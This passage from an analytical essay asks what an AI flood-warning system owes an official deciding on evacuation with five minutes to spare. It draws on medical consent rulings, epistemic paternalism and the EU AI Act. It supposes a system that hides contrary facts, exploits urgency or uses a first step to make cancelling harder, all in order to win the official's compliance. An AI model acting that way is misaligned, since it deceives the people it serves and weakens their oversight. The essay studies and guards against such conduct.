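Both courts recognised an exception for emergencies. In the American version, a doctor may treat without consent if the patient is unconscious or otherwise unable to consent, and if the harm from not treating is imminent and outweighs any harm the treatment threatens. The doctor should try to get a relative's consent, but may go ahead if there is no time.

The flood official is awake and able to decide, so a short deadline alone does not put them in this position. A closer parallel would be a night when nobody answers the telephone and the system sounds the sirens itself. Although the exception allows a doctor to act without asking, it does not allow a doctor who asks a conscious patient to mislead them because time is short.

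The courts also let doctors withhold a risk if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient, for instance by making them too distressed to decide rationally. Both courts limited this exception in almost the same way: doctors can't use it to stop a patient from making a choice the doctor thinks is wrong, as Montgomery's obstetrician had done. When the exception does apply, the American court suggested that the doctor may have to tell a close relative instead. Similarly, if a fact would make the official panic, the system should give it to a deputy.

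The American court also required doctors to produce evidence for any exception they rely on, partly because they are more likely to have the facts. A town could likewise require the operator of its flood system to record what the system left out and why. Otherwise, the operator could always blame the lack of time.

### Telling people afterwards

Research on emergency treatment raises a harder problem, because the patient may be unconscious and the treatment unproven. US federal rules in force since 1996 allow such research if the patient's life is in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the experimental one might benefit the patient directly. Researchers have to consult the community and publicise the study before it starts. If there is time, they must try to reach a representative of the patient. Afterwards, they must inform the patient or their family as soon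 as possible, and the patient can leave the study without penalty.

Doctors in some countries call this *deferred consent*, but the name is misleading, since nobody can consent to an injection they have already had. Patients can only decide what happens from then on, such as whether to continue the treatment. Similarly, explaining the rest of a flood forecast the next morning comes too late to inform the decision made overnight, but it can help the official judge whether to trust the next warning, and it lets residents know why they had to leave.

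Consulting people beforehand protects them more, because they can still change the plan. The town could hold a public meeting in the dry season about what a five-minute warning should contain and when the system may act without an official.

When reviewing a decision, the town should be careful about asking the official whether a missing fact would have made a difference. The American court thought a patient's answer to this question would be little more than a guess, perhaps influenced by knowing that the harm had happened. An official who evacuated a nursing home for a flood that never came might sincerely believe they would have waited if they had known about the gauge. It would be better to ask officials from another town who don't know how the night ended.

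### Agreeing to a short version

Patients can also choose to hear less. The Supreme Court accepted that a doctor need not discuss risks with someone who makes clear they would rather not. An official who says "Just give me the headline" seems to be making a similar choice.

That choice counts as consent only if the official knows that the system is leaving something out. An official who thinks a two-line warning is the whole case hasn't agreed to go without the rest.

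People who hear a shortened argument also need to know what kind of information was left out. An official who asks for only the main point has probably agreed to skip the equations, but not to miss a fault in the data. Describing each omission could take as long as including it, but the system could group the omissions under labels such as "technical detail", "problems with the data" and "facts that favour waiting". An official who sees that there are problems with the data can then ask about those first.

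Finally, officials need a way to get the rest of the information while it can still affect the decision. A button that opens the list of contrary facts would work, while an archive that opens on Monday would help only with the review. Officials must also be able to change their minds about seeing the details, since someone who didn't want them at 9:00 may want them when the engineer calls at 9:03.

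An official with five minutes can validly agree to a short version, even if the alternative is no advice at all, as long as nobody has created or exploited the hurry to get that agreement. If the system held back a finished forecast until the last moment, the official's consent would count for much less.

An official is less free than a patient to refuse to hear about a risk, because the patient mostly endangers herself while the official is deciding for a whole district. Residents could reasonably accept that their official skipped the hydrology, but not that the official refused to hear that moving people might kill some of them. The town should decide which facts officials can't refuse to hear, preferably with the residents' agreement.

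### Keeping evidence back for someone's own good

Suppose the official hasn't agreed to any omissions, and the system leaves out the false alarms because it predicts the official would give them too much weight. This is *epistemic paternalism*, which means controlling what evidence people receive, without consulting them, in order to improve their beliefs. It overlaps with rational manipulation, but someone can do it without arguing for any conclusion.

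Alvin Goldman introduced the term in 1991. He pointed out that courts often keep evidence of a defendant's earlier crimes from jurors, partly because jurors might give it too much weight. A school that leaves creationism out of biology lessons also controls the evidence its pupils see. More evidence doesn't always help people form true beliefs.

In his 2013 book *Epistemic Paternalism: A Defence*, Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij argues that people tend to be overconfident and to think others are more biased than themselves, so they often refuse help that would make their judgements more accurate, such as a statistical formula that outperforms a doctor's intuition. If they won't adopt such help voluntarily, someone may be justified in imposing it. Ahlstrom-Vij sets two conditions. The epistemic reasons for interfering must not conflict with other relevant reasons, and there must be good evidence that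 interfering will improve the beliefs of everyone it affects.

The second condition is hard for the flood system to meet. The town could test whether leaving out the false alarms helps by showing those from past floods to some officials, hiding them from others, and comparing the two groups' judgements. Even if hiding them helped on average, an experienced official who knew how to allow for the broken gauge would lose useful information. Explaining the false alarms takes only a few seconds, so hiding them also has to work better than explaining them.

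Courts also have a safeguard that the flood system lacks. A judge who isn't supposed to favour either verdict decides what jurors may hear, after both sides have had a chance to argue about it. A system that recommends evacuation and also chooses which evidence against it to hide acts as both advocate and judge. The case for paternalism is much stronger if someone with no stake in the recommendation sets the rule in advance.

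In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna describes a related worry about public health campaigns. Because vaccination programmes need public support, communicators may be tempted to focus on winning it and care less about how they do so. McKenna's main concern about persuasive AI is that a few powerful actors could dominate the arguments people use to discuss important issues, even if those arguments are genuine. The same concern applies to withholding evidence. An engineer who hides a fact misleads one official, but a developer who makes hiding such facts a rule for every town could leave nobody able to notice that the rule is wrong.

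Epistemic paternalism therefore seems defensible in the flood case only if explaining a fact would take too long, tests show that the fact misleads people, and someone independent has approved leaving it out. Even then, the town could publish the rule so officials know what kind of evidence they won't see.

### What current rules for AI cover

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique aims to distort people's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

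The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission interprets these words. The guidelines are not binding, as the notice *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) states, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on interpretation. A July 2026 amendment, described in the law firm Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), added two more bans to Article 5. The European Commission's *AI Act* page still lists harmful manipulation and deception first among the prohibited practices.

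The guidelines cover omission only indirectly. They treat a decision as informed if the person understands the relevant information, including the options and the risks and benefits of each. This resembles the American court's list for doctors, but the Commission uses it to judge whether a technique has impaired someone's decision, and does not require systems to provide that information. It also notes that accurate information can mislead, and lists *misdirection* (drawing attention to one thing so that people miss another) as a possible subliminal technique.

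The closest example to time pressure is "temporal manipulation", in which a system alters a user's perception of time and makes them impatient or dependent. An invented deadline is false information, so it would fit better under deceptive techniques, and a real deadline would fall under neither category.

Suppose the flood system hides the failure of the upstream gauge, the official orders an evacuation they would otherwise have postponed, and a resident dies on the way. All the ban's conditions might then be met. Nobody would have to prove that the developer intended manipulation, because the ban covers effects as well as aims and can apply to techniques a system learned in training. But if the system hid the same fact on a night when evacuating was unlikely to do significant harm, the ban would not apply. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, describes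 the threshold as high. It also notes that an emotional appeal falls outside the ban if the system is transparent and gives accurate information.

Developers' own rules have no such threshold of harm. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of the values and behaviour it wants its Claude models to have, says Claude should volunteer relevant information unless something outweighs this, and should not create false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. It includes false urgency among its examples of manipulating users against their interests. It also says honesty is even more important for Claude than for a person because, as AI systems become more capable and influential, people need to be able to trust what these systems tell them (quoted in thezvi, *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*).

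The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, counts deliberately withholding information as a form of lying if the information would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. This test is close to the courts' idea of a material fact, although the courts asked what would matter to a patient's decision.

These documents state how the companies intend their models to behave, but the models do not always behave that way. Anthropic acknowledges on the web page for *Claude's Constitution* that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the document.

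The International AI Safety Report 2026 reviews the evidence on AI risks, including manipulation, for governments. It makes no policy recommendations, so it sets no standard for what a system should disclose.

The medical judgments remain more useful to someone writing a short warning than a ban on deception or false urgency. Such a ban rules out some messages, but it doesn't help much in choosing which three of forty true facts to include. The materiality test is more helpful because the writer can use it to pick the facts that this official would want before deciding.

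### A message for the official

At nine o'clock, the system could send this:

> I recommend ordering the evacuation by 9:05, while the buses can still get out, because the river has a 40% chance of coming over the embankment tonight. Floods have followed about four in ten earlier forecasts at this level. The strongest reason for doubt is that the upstream gauge stopped reporting at noon. The last two warnings were also false alarms, caused by a gauge that the town has since replaced. You can check by ringing the warden. If the water is more than a metre below the top of the embankment, the chance of a flood falls to about 14%. The next screen lists what this message leaves out, including 16 facts that favour waiting.

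It takes about half a minute to read, which leaves time for the telephone call.

The first sentence gives the conclusion, the real deadline, and the system's confidence, with a record showing that that confidence is well calibrated. The recommendation assumes that the town has decided how much worse a flood would be than an unnecessary evacuation. If it hasn't, the system should state the break-even ratio of 2.5 and leave the comparison to the official.

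The second sentence gives the strongest contrary fact, which a system trained to get officials to obey would have most reason to hide. A token objection would be worse than none, because it would make a one-sided message look balanced. The town can guard against this by asking an engineer to read the full analysis of past nights and pick the strongest objection, then comparing it with the system's choice. The message mentions the false alarms because the official would probably want to know about them, and explains them to help the official give them the right weight.

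The check is useful because its result could change the decision. Suppose that, when this forecast is given, the water at nine o'clock is more than a metre below the top on 10% of nights that flood and 40% of nights that don't. Out of a hundred such nights, the warden would report low water on 28, and only four of those would flood (4 ÷ 28 ≈ 14%). If the harm of an evacuation is 1 and the harm of a flood with everyone in place is 4, evacuating every time has an expected harm of 1. Calling the warden first, and staying put when the water is low, reduces it to 0.88 (0.72 × 1 + 0.04 × 4). A suggestion to check the rainfall on a public website would seem just as open, but it would be useless if the forecast already included those figures.

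The system ends the message by telling the official that it has left things out, that some of them are reasons to wait, and where to find them, so that the official can consent to a short version.

A reversible first step would reduce how much the system has to justify in the first five minutes. Suppose loading the buses takes twenty of the thirty-five minutes, and the drive takes the other fifteen. The message could then begin "Start loading the buses by 9:05; you can still cancel until 9:25". Loading people and then taking them back inside does some harm, say 0.2. If the official will know by 9:25 whether a flood is coming, starting to load is worthwhile whenever the chance of flooding, *p*, satisfies

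*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0.2 < *p* × 4,

which means any chance above about 6%. Committing to a full evacuation at 9:05 would be worthwhile only above 25%. The official therefore needs much less evidence to start, and has twenty more minutes to read the contrary facts and call the engineer. In practice, those minutes are unlikely to settle the matter completely, so the real threshold would be somewhere between the two figures.

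Taking the first step can also make it harder to turn back. Once forty residents are sitting on buses, cancelling may feel like admitting a mistake, and a system trying to bring about an evacuation could ask for the loading mainly to make cancelling harder. The message should therefore state what would justify cancelling, such as a low reading from the warden, and the system should remind the official before 9:25 that they can still call it off.
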